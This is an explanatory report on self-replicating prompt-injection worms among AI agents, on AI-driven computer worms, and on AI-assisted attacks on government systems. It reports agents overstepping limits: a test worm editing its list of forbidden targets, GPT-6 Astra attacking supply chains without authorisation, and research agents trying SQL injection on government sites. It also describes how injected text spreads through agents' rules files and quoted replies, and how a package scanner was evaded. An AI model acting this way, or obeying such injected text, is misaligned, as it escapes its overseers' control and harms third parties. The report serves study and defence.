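
The same approach worked on Hermes Agent, a separate program with a similar design. Hermes scans packages before installing them, and the scanner blocked the original versions every time. After the researchers adapted the packages to get past it, the worm succeeded in 57% of trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for packages on OpenClaw.

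### The safeguard that nobody had switched on

Many owners try to protect their agents by writing safety rules for them. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules from the OpenClaw community on four of the models. Without any rules, the worm had succeeded 65% of the time on these models. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside text as data brought it to 53%, a difference too small to mean much in 180 trials. The strictest set, which told the agent never to change its own files at an outsider's request, lowered it to 37%. When the strictest set failed, it was usually because the agent had the owner's rule and the attacker's text in the same file, gave them equal weight, and followed the more specific one.

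Controls outside the model did better, though the two that OpenClaw offers have very different effects.

| Control | Text saved in the agent's rules | Command carried out | Text passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands the agent can run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting which commands an agent could run protected the infected machine but hardly slowed the worm. The agent could still edit its rules and send messages, so it became what the paper calls an "asymptomatic carrier". Its owner would see no damage, but every agent it messaged would be at risk.

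The sandbox stopped the attack in every trial with every model. It confines the agent's changes to a temporary container, which the software deletes at the end of the session, so the worm's text never reaches the real rules file. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement. But it works by blocking the storing step. Morris II spread through replies and saved mail without touching a settings file, so the AgentWorm results give little reason to think that this sandbox would stop it. A sandbox that discards an agent's changes may also make the agent less useful, but the paper does not measure this.

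Hardly anyone seems to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where people share code, for OpenClaw settings files and found 82 they could analyse, none with the sandbox switched on. Fifty of these files came from real use, as backups or active deployments, and none of the fifty limited commands either. The owners of 31 of the fifty had thought about security enough to require a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't block text that arrives through a channel the agent is meant to read.

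The sample is small, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Even a random sample of fifty could contain no sandboxes if about 6% of all setups had one. Owners probably leave the controls off partly because they are inconvenient. One owner reported that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and stopped doing it. The paper recommends that OpenClaw switch the sandbox on by default.

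### Would it keep spreading?

If each infected agent exposes two others, each with a 63% chance of infection, it infects an average of R = 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 agents, and the outbreak grows. If half of the contacts run in a sandbox, only one of the two is vulnerable. R falls to 0.63, and an outbreak reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 agents, including the first. The sandboxes also protect agents outside them, much as vaccination protects unvaccinated people.

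Sandboxing half the agents is no longer enough when each agent has more contacts. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per agent in each cycle of interaction, which gives R = 5 × 0.63 = 3.15. About 68% of agents would then need a sandbox to bring R below 1. For a population of 40,000 agents, they projected that 95% to 97% would be infected in the long run if owners cleaned up 5% of the infected agents in each cycle, and 37% to 58% if owners cleaned up half.

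These projections depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The five contacts are an assumption, and a "cycle" has no fixed length, so a projected outbreak could last hours or months. The model also assumes that agents mix freely, which agents in a closed team do not.

The 63% is also uncertain. It gives equal weight to five models and three routes, but real users and attackers would not be spread so evenly across them. An attacker would choose the route that works best, which pushes the figure up. Zhang and colleagues list several things that push it down: real chats are full of other messages, people may notice an odd request and step in, some owners change the default settings, and some platforms shorten or filter long messages. They expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs did. The size of the difference matters because, with two contacts, the outbreak stops growing once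 the success rate drops below 50%.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, came closer than any laboratory experiment to showing what happens when agents read strangers' text all day. Its agents were worth attacking because many were also used elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the network's first 40 days.

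People did try to inject instructions there. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how they got past a check meant to admit only agents, then posted spam and hidden prompts in bulk. So people were behind some of the apparent attacks by agents on other agents. Even the real agents followed configuration files in which owners had specified their agents' beliefs, personality and posting habits.

It is unclear how often the injections worked. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the most effective attacks were philosophical appeals to agents to liberate themselves, rather than injections, and that the site's voting system amplified these appeals. Upvotes are a poor measure of control, though, because an agent can upvote a post without handing over its owner's files.

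Zerhoudi and colleagues found two habits that probably made the agents harder to infect. Nearly 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, so many agents may have been paying little attention to what they read. The agents also ignored mild guidance, such as a request to stay on topic, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they ran. This fits the AgentWorm results, where the attack depended on getting text into the file that the agent follows every time it starts, which influences the agent much more than a request in a post does.

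Moltbook's exposed database was a more direct danger. The cloud security company Wiz discovered it, as Reuters reported at the time and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) recounts. Anyone with an agent's access key could have posted under that agent's name without having to persuade the agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found leaked keys in the posts themselves, along with discussions of how to carry out attacks.

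Nobody has confirmed that an instruction on Moltbook spread from agent to agent on its own. Researchers would have to trace one text from a first agent to a second and then to a third, and show that it kept spreading after the attacker stopped posting it. The public posts show that copies exist, but not why an agent made one or what the agent's settings contained. A few people with many accounts could produce the same pattern by hand. The lack of confirmation is therefore only weak evidence that no such spread took place.

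### OpenAI's discovery and a rumour

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed another laboratory case, in which some of its own models could be infected. It had found the problem in June while using GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models so that they learn to resist. OpenAI had given GPT-Red the extra aim of making its target repeat the injected text where others could read it.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, describes three of the attacks. In the simplest, a user asked an agent to answer an email and book a training session. Hidden instructions in the email changed the language of the agent's reply and made the agent include the original message in full, so the reply carried the instructions to the next reader. In the second, a false warning in a dataset led the agent to delete a report and copy the attack into a file. In the third, an agent followed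 a series of workplace chat messages, each a little further from its task, until it forwarded the attack to other people. The first two attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the third worked on the larger GPT-5.5.

No part of the email attack was dangerous in itself. People often ask for a reply in a certain language, and email programs routinely quote the original message, so a filter for harmful commands would find little to flag. The attack also didn't need to change the agent's settings, so a sandbox like OpenClaw's would not have stopped it.

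All of this happened in training environments. OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tools, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI said it was publishing the finding because the type of attack was new, not because it had caused an incident.

OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks it trains new models to resist. That training can help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails six times less often on its hardest test of direct injections. If AgentWorm's 63% fell by the same factor, to 10.5%, an infected agent would need ten contacts to push R above 1. But the test does not measure self-replication, and many agents will keep running older or cheaper models. CBINEWS speculates that the training could instead teach models to pass on self-replicating prompts more discreetly, but offers no evidence.

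The disclosure soon became mixed up with a more alarming story. The American politician Andrew Yang had said on CNBC that the head of one laboratory believed models in training had already left self-replicating code on forums and websites. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI自曝*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, presented OpenAI's report as support, under a headline suggesting that models might have secretly planted such prompts all over the internet. The report doesn't support that, because it describes attacks that OpenAI provoked on purpose in closed environments. OpenAI's agents did leave messages on public wikis, but those contained answers and tips that other agents could choose to read and use, and didn't make them copy the messages.

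A long period without an outbreak may not be very reassuring. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), Miessler argues that attackers may already be collecting email addresses and other ways to reach people's agents, and waiting until enough people have connected an agent to their inbox. He expects that point to come in late 2026 or early 2027. He gives no evidence that anyone has such a list, but attackers do have a reason to wait. A worm released while few people have such agents would probably die out, and it would show defenders what to look for.

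## Can malware that carries its own AI spread between computers?

Miessler's prompt worm could reach only people who have connected an AI agent to their inbox. An AI-driven worm breaks into the computer itself, so it has far more targets, including office servers, printers and security cameras that have never run an agent. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built one in 2026, and within a week it had copied itself to about 62% of the machines on a test network that had no security software. Nobody has publicly reported one outside a laboratory.

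### How ordinary worms work, and why patches stop them

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the first famous one in 1988. It could infect the same machine repeatedly, and the extra copies used so much processing power that large parts of the early internet came to a standstill. The consultancy Eraneos says it infected over 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

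The WannaCry worm encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days in May 2017, and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It exploited a single Windows flaw, using an attack method that the US National Security Agency had developed and the Shadow Brokers group had leaked the month before. The method did not work on machines with the patch Microsoft had issued in March. An accidental kill switch in the worm halted it after seven hours, according to Halstead and Righetti (2026) in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage, and that NotPetya, which used the same leaked method that June, caused about $10 billion.

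A conventional worm carries attacks chosen before its release. Each machine patched against those attacks lowers the chance that an attempted infection succeeds, and once enough machines are patched, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average (R drops below 1). An AI-driven worm examines each machine and works out an attack for it, so a patch blocks only one of the possible routes in.

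### A week on a test network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* simulated a company network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices such as a camera, a printer and a smart-home controller. The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were careless mistakes, such as default passwords.

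The worm combined a language model with a program that directed it. The model was an open-weight one from 2025, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. It fitted on one high-end graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Small models tend to lose track of long jobs, so the program split the attack into stages and gave the model only the information and tools it needed for each stage.

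A camera cannot run a model of that size, so the worm's copies divide the work. A copy that takes over a machine with a suitable GPU is meant to install the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to it. The copies also share stolen passwords and reserve targets so two of them do not attack the same machine. The worm is therefore a multi-agent system, and most of its copies could not function if someone cut the links between them.

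The researchers released one copy, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. On average the worm found the weakness on 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The copying went through about five generations in a typical run and reached seven in two runs.

The paper also states that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure matches the worm's success rate among machines whose weakness it had found (23.1/31.3). The Hacker News (2026) interprets it similarly, as a share of the machines the worm actively targeted.

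| Step | Success rate | Common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness | 82% of attempts | The model imagined flaws that did not exist, or fixed on harmless services |
| Gain administrator control | 44% of attempts | The attack code contained mistakes |
| Copy itself to the captured machine | 88% of captured machines | Supporting software would not install |

The model usually chose a sensible attack but wrote it out badly. Faulty code, such as mismatched quotation marks or wrong settings, caused 66% of the failures in the second step. Copying worked well largely because the researchers had written special tools for it. Without those tools, the model kept making errors when it tried to set up the worm on a new machine.

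The worm made up for many failures by trying again. If every attempt had the same 44% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³). After a week the worm controlled only 70% of the machines, which suggests that it kept failing on the same ones. It had particular trouble with web applications and Windows.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. When given published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is the best evidence that the worm can use attacks its makers did not build in, so companies may have only days to install a patch. Ari Herbert-Voss, head of the security company RunSybil, told Fortune (2026) that organisations that patch at human speed will fall behind.

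The worm was slow, however. It needed hundreds of answers from the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly three machines a day. The number of infected machines grew linearly at first, although it should grow exponentially when every copy attacks new targets. One likely reason is that all the copies in a run shared a fixed amount of computing power, enough for about ten requests at a time.

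### Why another infection costs the attacker nothing

The paper puts the attacker's cost of infecting one more machine at zero. The worm runs its model on stolen GPUs, so its victims pay for the hardware and electricity. If an attacker instead used a commercial model and paid $5 in fees per machine, infecting 100,000 machines would cost $500,000, and the company that sells the model could notice and close the account. The worm has no such account, and a model company's refusals and usage limits don't affect it either.

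Conventional worms also spread at almost no extra cost, but they try the same attacks everywhere. A skilled hacker can tailor an attack to one system, but that takes time and money, so hackers usually do this only for valuable targets. An AI-driven worm could tailor its attacks as cheaply as a conventional worm spreads, which might make it worthwhile to attack small firms that skilled hackers would ignore.

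The zero-cost figure leaves out the cost of building the worm and the risk of getting caught. Stolen computing power is also limited. If the worm has captured only a few GPUs, its copies have to wait for the AI's answers.

### How well the objections hold up

In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University called the experiment a proof of concept in a "target-rich test environment". The researchers did make every machine vulnerable. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine, it would capture about one machine every three days instead of three a day.

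But the weaknesses were realistic, since the researchers took them from public lists of flaws and techniques that real attackers use. They didn't tell the worm which machine had which weakness. According to U of T Engineering, software updates can't fix some of these weaknesses, such as weak passwords and badly set-up servers.

Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University told Live Science that the claim that the worm "could potentially target almost any device" is "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any connected device with vulnerable software can in principle be attacked. He recommends the usual defences, such as prompt patching and strong passwords. These would have removed many of the weaknesses in the experiment, but because the worm can look for another weakness, an owner would have to fix every one on a machine to be safe from it.

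The experiment leaves more doubt about hardware. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all 15 runs, so the five machines meant to have GPUs had none. Each copy of the worm sent its questions for the model back through its parent copies to the first machine, which passed them to a shared pool of GPUs outside the network. The paper argues that removing any one machine would not stop the worm, but in these runs, switching off the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

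The researchers tested the missing step separately by giving the worm administrator passwords for the five GPU machines. It installed a working model and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The worm can therefore spread and can usually set up its own model, but the experiments did not show it doing both for a week using only captured hardware. Five machines with suitable GPUs out of 33 is also a generous proportion. The paper estimates that manufacturers have shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, but an ordinary office may not have any.

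Smaller models may weaken the hardware objection. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, suggests that small models may be only months from copying themselves across cheap devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another demonstration, described in *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), the researchers split a program across 15 TV boxes, each of which supplied a little computing power.

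Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, it would spread from one device to about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. Owners would have plenty of time to notice, but few people check their televisions for malware.

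Agee also argued that the worm is noisy, and that even basic monitoring could flag some of its activity. The researchers agree that it was noisy. It communicated in unusual ways, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. The model probably takes up tens of gigabytes, so copying it around a network should also be conspicuous. However, the researchers gave the worm no means of hiding, to make it less useful to criminals. They think a real attacker could have it delete logs and imitate normal traffic. Nobody has tested how well a small model would do this.

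The most serious objection is probably that nobody was defending the network. It had no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring, and every machine could reach every other. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said the result of a similar test by the research group Palisade might look "far less scary" in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The Toronto researchers acknowledge that they did not test their worm against active defences. They suggest dividing networks into sections, which lowers R by giving each infected machine fewer contacts.

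One accident suggests how hard a late clean-up could be. In a run they later left out of their averages, the researchers had mistakenly included a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one, and it used the passwords to reinfect the network. In a real outbreak, defenders would have to change every stolen password as well as remove every copy.

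### What more powerful models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack of 32 steps. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The conditions favoured the model because, as AISI acknowledges, the test networks had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alerts.

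Some models can also find flaws that nobody planted. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered exploitable zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in browsers and operating systems without human help. This weakens the argument that AI can break into only those systems that researchers have deliberately made vulnerable.

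GPT-6 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The rating applies to models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, shows that the model still has limits. In tests on real software and hardware, it solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

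All these tests measure whether a model can break into computers, but not whether it can then copy itself to them and attack others from there. A worm could not carry Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, because their developers have not released the weights. A worm that used either model would have to contact the developer's servers through an account, which the developer could close.

That protection may not last, since open-weight models have been catching up. AISI found in 2025 that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in its cyber tests, and it measured smaller gaps in 2026. It cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability by models such as Mythos Preview. Even if they do, the first open models with such abilities may be too large to run on one captured GPU.

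A powerful model could also make worms more dangerous without being inside one. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to another WannaCry is finding what they call an "elite exploit", an attack method that works on widely used software, gives high-level control and needs no action by the user. If an AI model found one, a person could put it into a conventional worm, which runs no model and could spread as fast as WannaCry did.

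Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and forecasters in 2025 and early 2026 about a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such methods. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so the results are a rough guide. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, a forecast Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative because of Mythos.

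The Toronto researchers disagree about the obstacle, arguing that most real attacks rely on known flaws and bad configuration, so a worm only needs a model good enough to exploit those. Each argument could be right about a different kind of worm. A worm with an elite exploit could infect a huge number of similar computers in hours. One with a small model would spread more slowly, over days or weeks, through networks of different kinds of computers, and would be harder to stop with a single patch.

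### Worms outside the laboratory

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman still described worms that carry small models as something for the near future. The lack of reported cases doesn't prove that none exist, because such a worm could attack each machine differently, and investigators might mistake the break-ins for unrelated incidents. In most of the AI misuse that companies do report, people direct the attacks. In a threat report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) considers the greatest danger to be that AI makes every stage of an attack faster and cheaper, rather than that it writes exploits.

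Worms already spread through software packages, and some have used AI tools. The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public collection of components for JavaScript programs. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched their computer for logins and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which other developers then installed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 affected packages. A second version appeared that November.

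Shai-Hulud did not carry a model, and its method of spreading was fixed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thought with moderate confidence that someone had used a language model to write part of its code. A few weeks earlier, attackers had put malware into Nx, a popular set of programming tools. That malware prompted AI assistants already on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys, but it did not spread by itself.

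In February 2026, the security company Socket described a worm that combined the two approaches. It spread through npm packages and planted a malicious tool in the settings of AI coding assistants. It also contained a component that would have used a model on the victim's machine to rewrite the worm's code and avoid detection, but this was switched off in the copies Socket found. The worm comes closer to being AI-driven, but the model would have disguised it rather than chosen its attacks.

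A worm could also get out by accident during testing. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models. ReversingLabs, a security company, cites an AISI report of 19 cases in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during cyber tests. The Toronto worm had a list of machines it was forbidden to attack, and several times it edited the list to remove its next target. It stayed inside the test network because the researchers had placed the key controls outside the machines it could take over.

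## Could an infection spread through government systems?

Malware has already spread through public bodies without help from AI, most famously in Britain's health service in 2017. There is no public case of an AI-driven worm or a self-replicating prompt moving from one government agency to another. In late 2026, attackers used AI agents to break into American government systems. People chose those targets, and nobody has published evidence that an infection passed from one agency to the next, even though many agencies reported breaches within a few weeks.

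### Old software, shared networks and new assistants

Governments run a lot of old software. The British government's *State of Digital Government Review* (2025) estimated that 28% of central government's systems in 2024 were "legacy" technology, which is outdated and hard to maintain or protect. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain, reported the same year that departments had at least 228 such systems. Assessors who examined 58 critical government systems found significant gaps in their defences. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, listed the 11 federal systems that most needed replacing in 2025. Seven had known security weaknesses.

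Public bodies also share networks and suppliers. Police forces across the United States look up suspects in one FBI database, the National Crime Information Center, and many departments buy their email and cloud storage from the same few companies. Old software makes an attack on a given machine more likely to succeed, and shared networks let it reach more machines, so both raise the reproduction number, R.

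Governments added AI assistants more recently. GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British officials tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email and documents. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that started with Google's Gemini, to about three million military, civilian and contract staff.

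These figures show how many people could use an assistant, but not what the assistants can do. An assistant that only summarises documents for one official has no channel for infecting another official's assistant. Cybersecurity agencies in the US, Britain and Australia warned in May 2026 that every component of an agent system gives attackers another way in, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

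### How an infection could travel

Someone could hide a self-replicating prompt in an email to a city council about a housing payment. If the council's assistant copied the prompt into a query to the national benefits office, the assistant there would receive it from another public body rather than from a stranger.

The FBI covers part of this route in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, a notice of 5 December 2026 (I-120526-PSA). (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under an executive order.) The FBI warns that attackers can hide prompts in emails, invoices and customer tickets. It advises requiring a person's approval before a system that reads such material can make payments, modify records or change settings.

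That rule would prevent much of the damage, but it might not stop the spread, because sending an email is not on the list. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the attacking text spread through an ordinary reply that quoted the original message. The council's assistant could follow the FBI's rule and still pass the instruction to the benefits office. To prevent this, an agency would also have to control what its assistants send.

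A second route is a supplier's software update, which can spread an infection without AI at either end. Agencies install updates because they trust the supplier and because old versions have flaws. If an attacker gets malicious code into an update, the supplier delivers it to every customer, and the agencies that install updates fastest are infected first.

Attackers can also steal a machine credential, which is a key or password that one program uses to log in to another. No person takes part in the login, so it can't require a code from someone's phone. Suppose a payroll company holds permanent keys to the staff records of 40 agencies. A thief who copies the keys from the company's server can log in to all 40 agencies' records, and the logins look like normal payroll work. The FBI says that attackers are already hijacking the accounts that programs use, and recommends short-lived keys that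 each allow only one narrow task. A key that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to a thief who tries it the next day. But an intruder who still controls the payroll server can keep requesting new keys, so limiting what each key allows matters at least as much as making it expire quickly.

### WannaCry in the health service

In 2017, the self-spreading malware WannaCry infected linked organisations in the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The National Audit Office found that it spread over the internet and through N3, the broadband network that connected NHS sites, but not through the NHS email system. Every infected organisation had computers running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Better management of their internet-facing firewalls would also have protected them, even without the patch.

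A 2018 NHS review found that the WannaCry worm disrupted 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The worm infected 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but still had disruptions, for example because they had shut down their email or other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 of about 7,450 family doctors' practices, or 8%.

The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was over 19,000. In 2018 the health department put the cost at about £92 million, including roughly £19 million in lost patient care. Most of the rest went on restoring computer systems in the weeks afterwards. The British and American governments blamed North Korean hackers.

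Nobody had aimed the worm at the NHS. It reached hospitals because they had the same Windows flaw as companies in many other countries, so an attacker can disrupt a government without targeting it. An outbreak can also do harm well beyond the infected machines, since more trusts suffered disruption without an infection than with one.

### The SolarWinds update

The SolarWinds attack reached far more organisations than WannaCry did in the NHS, without any malware that copied itself. According to a 2022 GAO report, attackers broke into SolarWinds in 2019 and hid code in updates to Orion, its network-monitoring program. The company unknowingly sent these updates to nearly 18,000 customers. The code gave the attackers a way in, which they used only against targets they had picked. In February 2021 the White House said the organisations they had broken into this way included nine federal agencies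 and about 100 companies.

That is about 0.6% of the customers who had received the code (109/18,000). The update went directly from one hub to thousands of organisations, and people decided what happened next. The American government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, but Russia denies responsibility.

The attackers probably stopped at so few for two reasons. Exploring a network by hand takes skilled people a long time, and each additional break-in increased the risk that someone would discover the whole operation. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020, after the attackers had broken into FireEye itself. AI agents make skilled labor less of a constraint, because a program can explore many networks at once, but they do much less to reduce the risk of discovery. An attacker who used agents on all 18,000 customers would have been far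 easier to detect than the SVR was.

### Four claims about 2026

Reports about AI and government hacking in 2026 often run four different claims together.

| Claim | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People use AI agents to attack governments | Documented, including successful break-ins |
| Agents on other errands try to hack government sites | Documented; the attempts on an American and a Canadian site failed |
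| AI-driven malware spreads by itself from agency to agency | No public case; WannaCry spread between public bodies without AI |
| Government agents infect one another with prompts | No public case; researchers have shown the mechanism only in tests |

If people are choosing each target, arresting them or shutting down their servers can end the attacks, but a worm or a self-replicating prompt would keep spreading without those people or servers.

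### Artex and the attacks on American agencies

Artex is the attack tool at the centre of the American cases. A Chinese cybersecurity engineer published it on GitHub in August, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and later took it down, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still circulate.

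A person gives Artex a goal in ordinary words, and its AI agents turn the goal into commands. The agents look for ways into a target, try them, and can then steal data. Constantin (2026) explains in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that the tool has no model of its own and uses outside ones. It typically tries large numbers of known attacks against unpatched systems. The FBI said in a November alert that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

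The best evidence that such tools have worked against governments comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that by November the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers used Artex and similar tools, such as Cairn and PentAGI. CISA found that the tools make attacks faster and let attackers try more targets and more routes into each, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target.

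CISA has not said how many agencies it helped. The FBI's December notice reports that AI-enabled campaigns have hit government and law enforcement since at least October. It draws on the bureau's own investigations and victims' reports, and lists 102 internet addresses and other technical traces that defenders can look for. But as Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, the bureau named no victims or attackers and announced no arrests. The notice is therefore good evidence that the attacks are happening, but weak evidence of how much damage they did.

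*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that many government bodies had disclosed breaches in recent weeks, including the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the FBI and the federal courts. The article does not attribute every breach to AI, and some may not have involved it.

The same caution applies to a series of failures in mid-November that hit Microsoft 365, several large banks and air traffic across the United States. They began at about the time of the FBI's first Artex alert, but according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), officials did not link any of them to the tool, and technical faults explained several.

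### The suspected Chinese intrusions

On 4 December, *The New York Times* reported that American officials now suspect hackers tied to China in several recent breaches, including breaches of systems that the CIA and the FBI use. Some officials and experts also thought these hackers had probably used Artex against the National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Officials believed AI had probably helped the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

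This attribution rests mainly on unnamed officials, who call it likely but not certain. The security company SpyCloud gave the newspaper research on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented, which may be firmer evidence. The use of Artex does not by itself identify the hackers, because the tool was public for weeks and copies are easy to find. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing routinely denies such allegations, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

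The intrusions succeeded, but Constantin notes that their significance was unclear. A breach of a system "used by the CIA" could expose secret files or only routine information on an unclassified network. Joe Lin, who runs the American hacking company Twenty, said that attackers who use these tools trade stealth and depth for speed. If he is right, the tools may be better at getting into many agencies than at staying hidden in one, as spies usually want to do.

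An earlier case has stronger evidence about the role of AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including government agencies. The company could see the attackers' sessions and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, though people still picked the targets and approved the most important steps. It said the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

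### The Mexican breach

An attacker does not need a state's resources to do this. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies over roughly a month. The data reportedly included records relating to 195 million taxpayers. Gambit Security, an Israeli company that had recovered the hacker's conversations with Claude, provided the finding. According to Gambit, Claude first warned against the hacker's requests but later complied. The company did not identify the hacker or link the attack to any government.

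Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated and banned the accounts involved, so the misuse of its model is well established. The extent of the theft is less certain, because Mexico's electoral institute, one of the alleged victims, said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco also denied a breach.

If Gambit is right about the scale, one person with a commercial AI model got data from several public bodies. But the hacker connected them. Nothing in the published account suggests that the malware or the model moved from one Mexican agency to another by itself.

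### Agents looking for statistics

In other cases nobody seems to have asked for an attack. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found signs of AI agents in the public records of urlquery.net, which visits web addresses to check whether they are safe, and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Both services fetch pages on a user's behalf, so an agent with restricted internet access could use them to reach sites it could not open directly. Transluce's *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates this use to at least as early as 6 March, two months before the earliest known activity in the other incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

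A week later they described two failed attempts to hack government sites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the targets as the US Department of Education's civil rights data and Library and Archives Canada. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the American site, or over two a second if they continued all day. At one point they tried a basic SQL injection, an attack on the site's database.

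The agents seem to have been looking only for statistics. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the data matched a question about school counsellors and racist bullying in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well AI systems do research online. The agents in Canada were looking for divorce figures. An agent that cannot find a number through a site's normal search may try an unusual method, much as OpenAI's agents looked for other ways to pass when a task was impossible.

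Agents also used aggressive methods short of hacking on the sites of the White House, several federal departments and five states, and sometimes broke a site's explicit rules. Cable and colleagues found no case of an agent obtaining information that was not already public, and officials in both countries reported no sign of a compromise.

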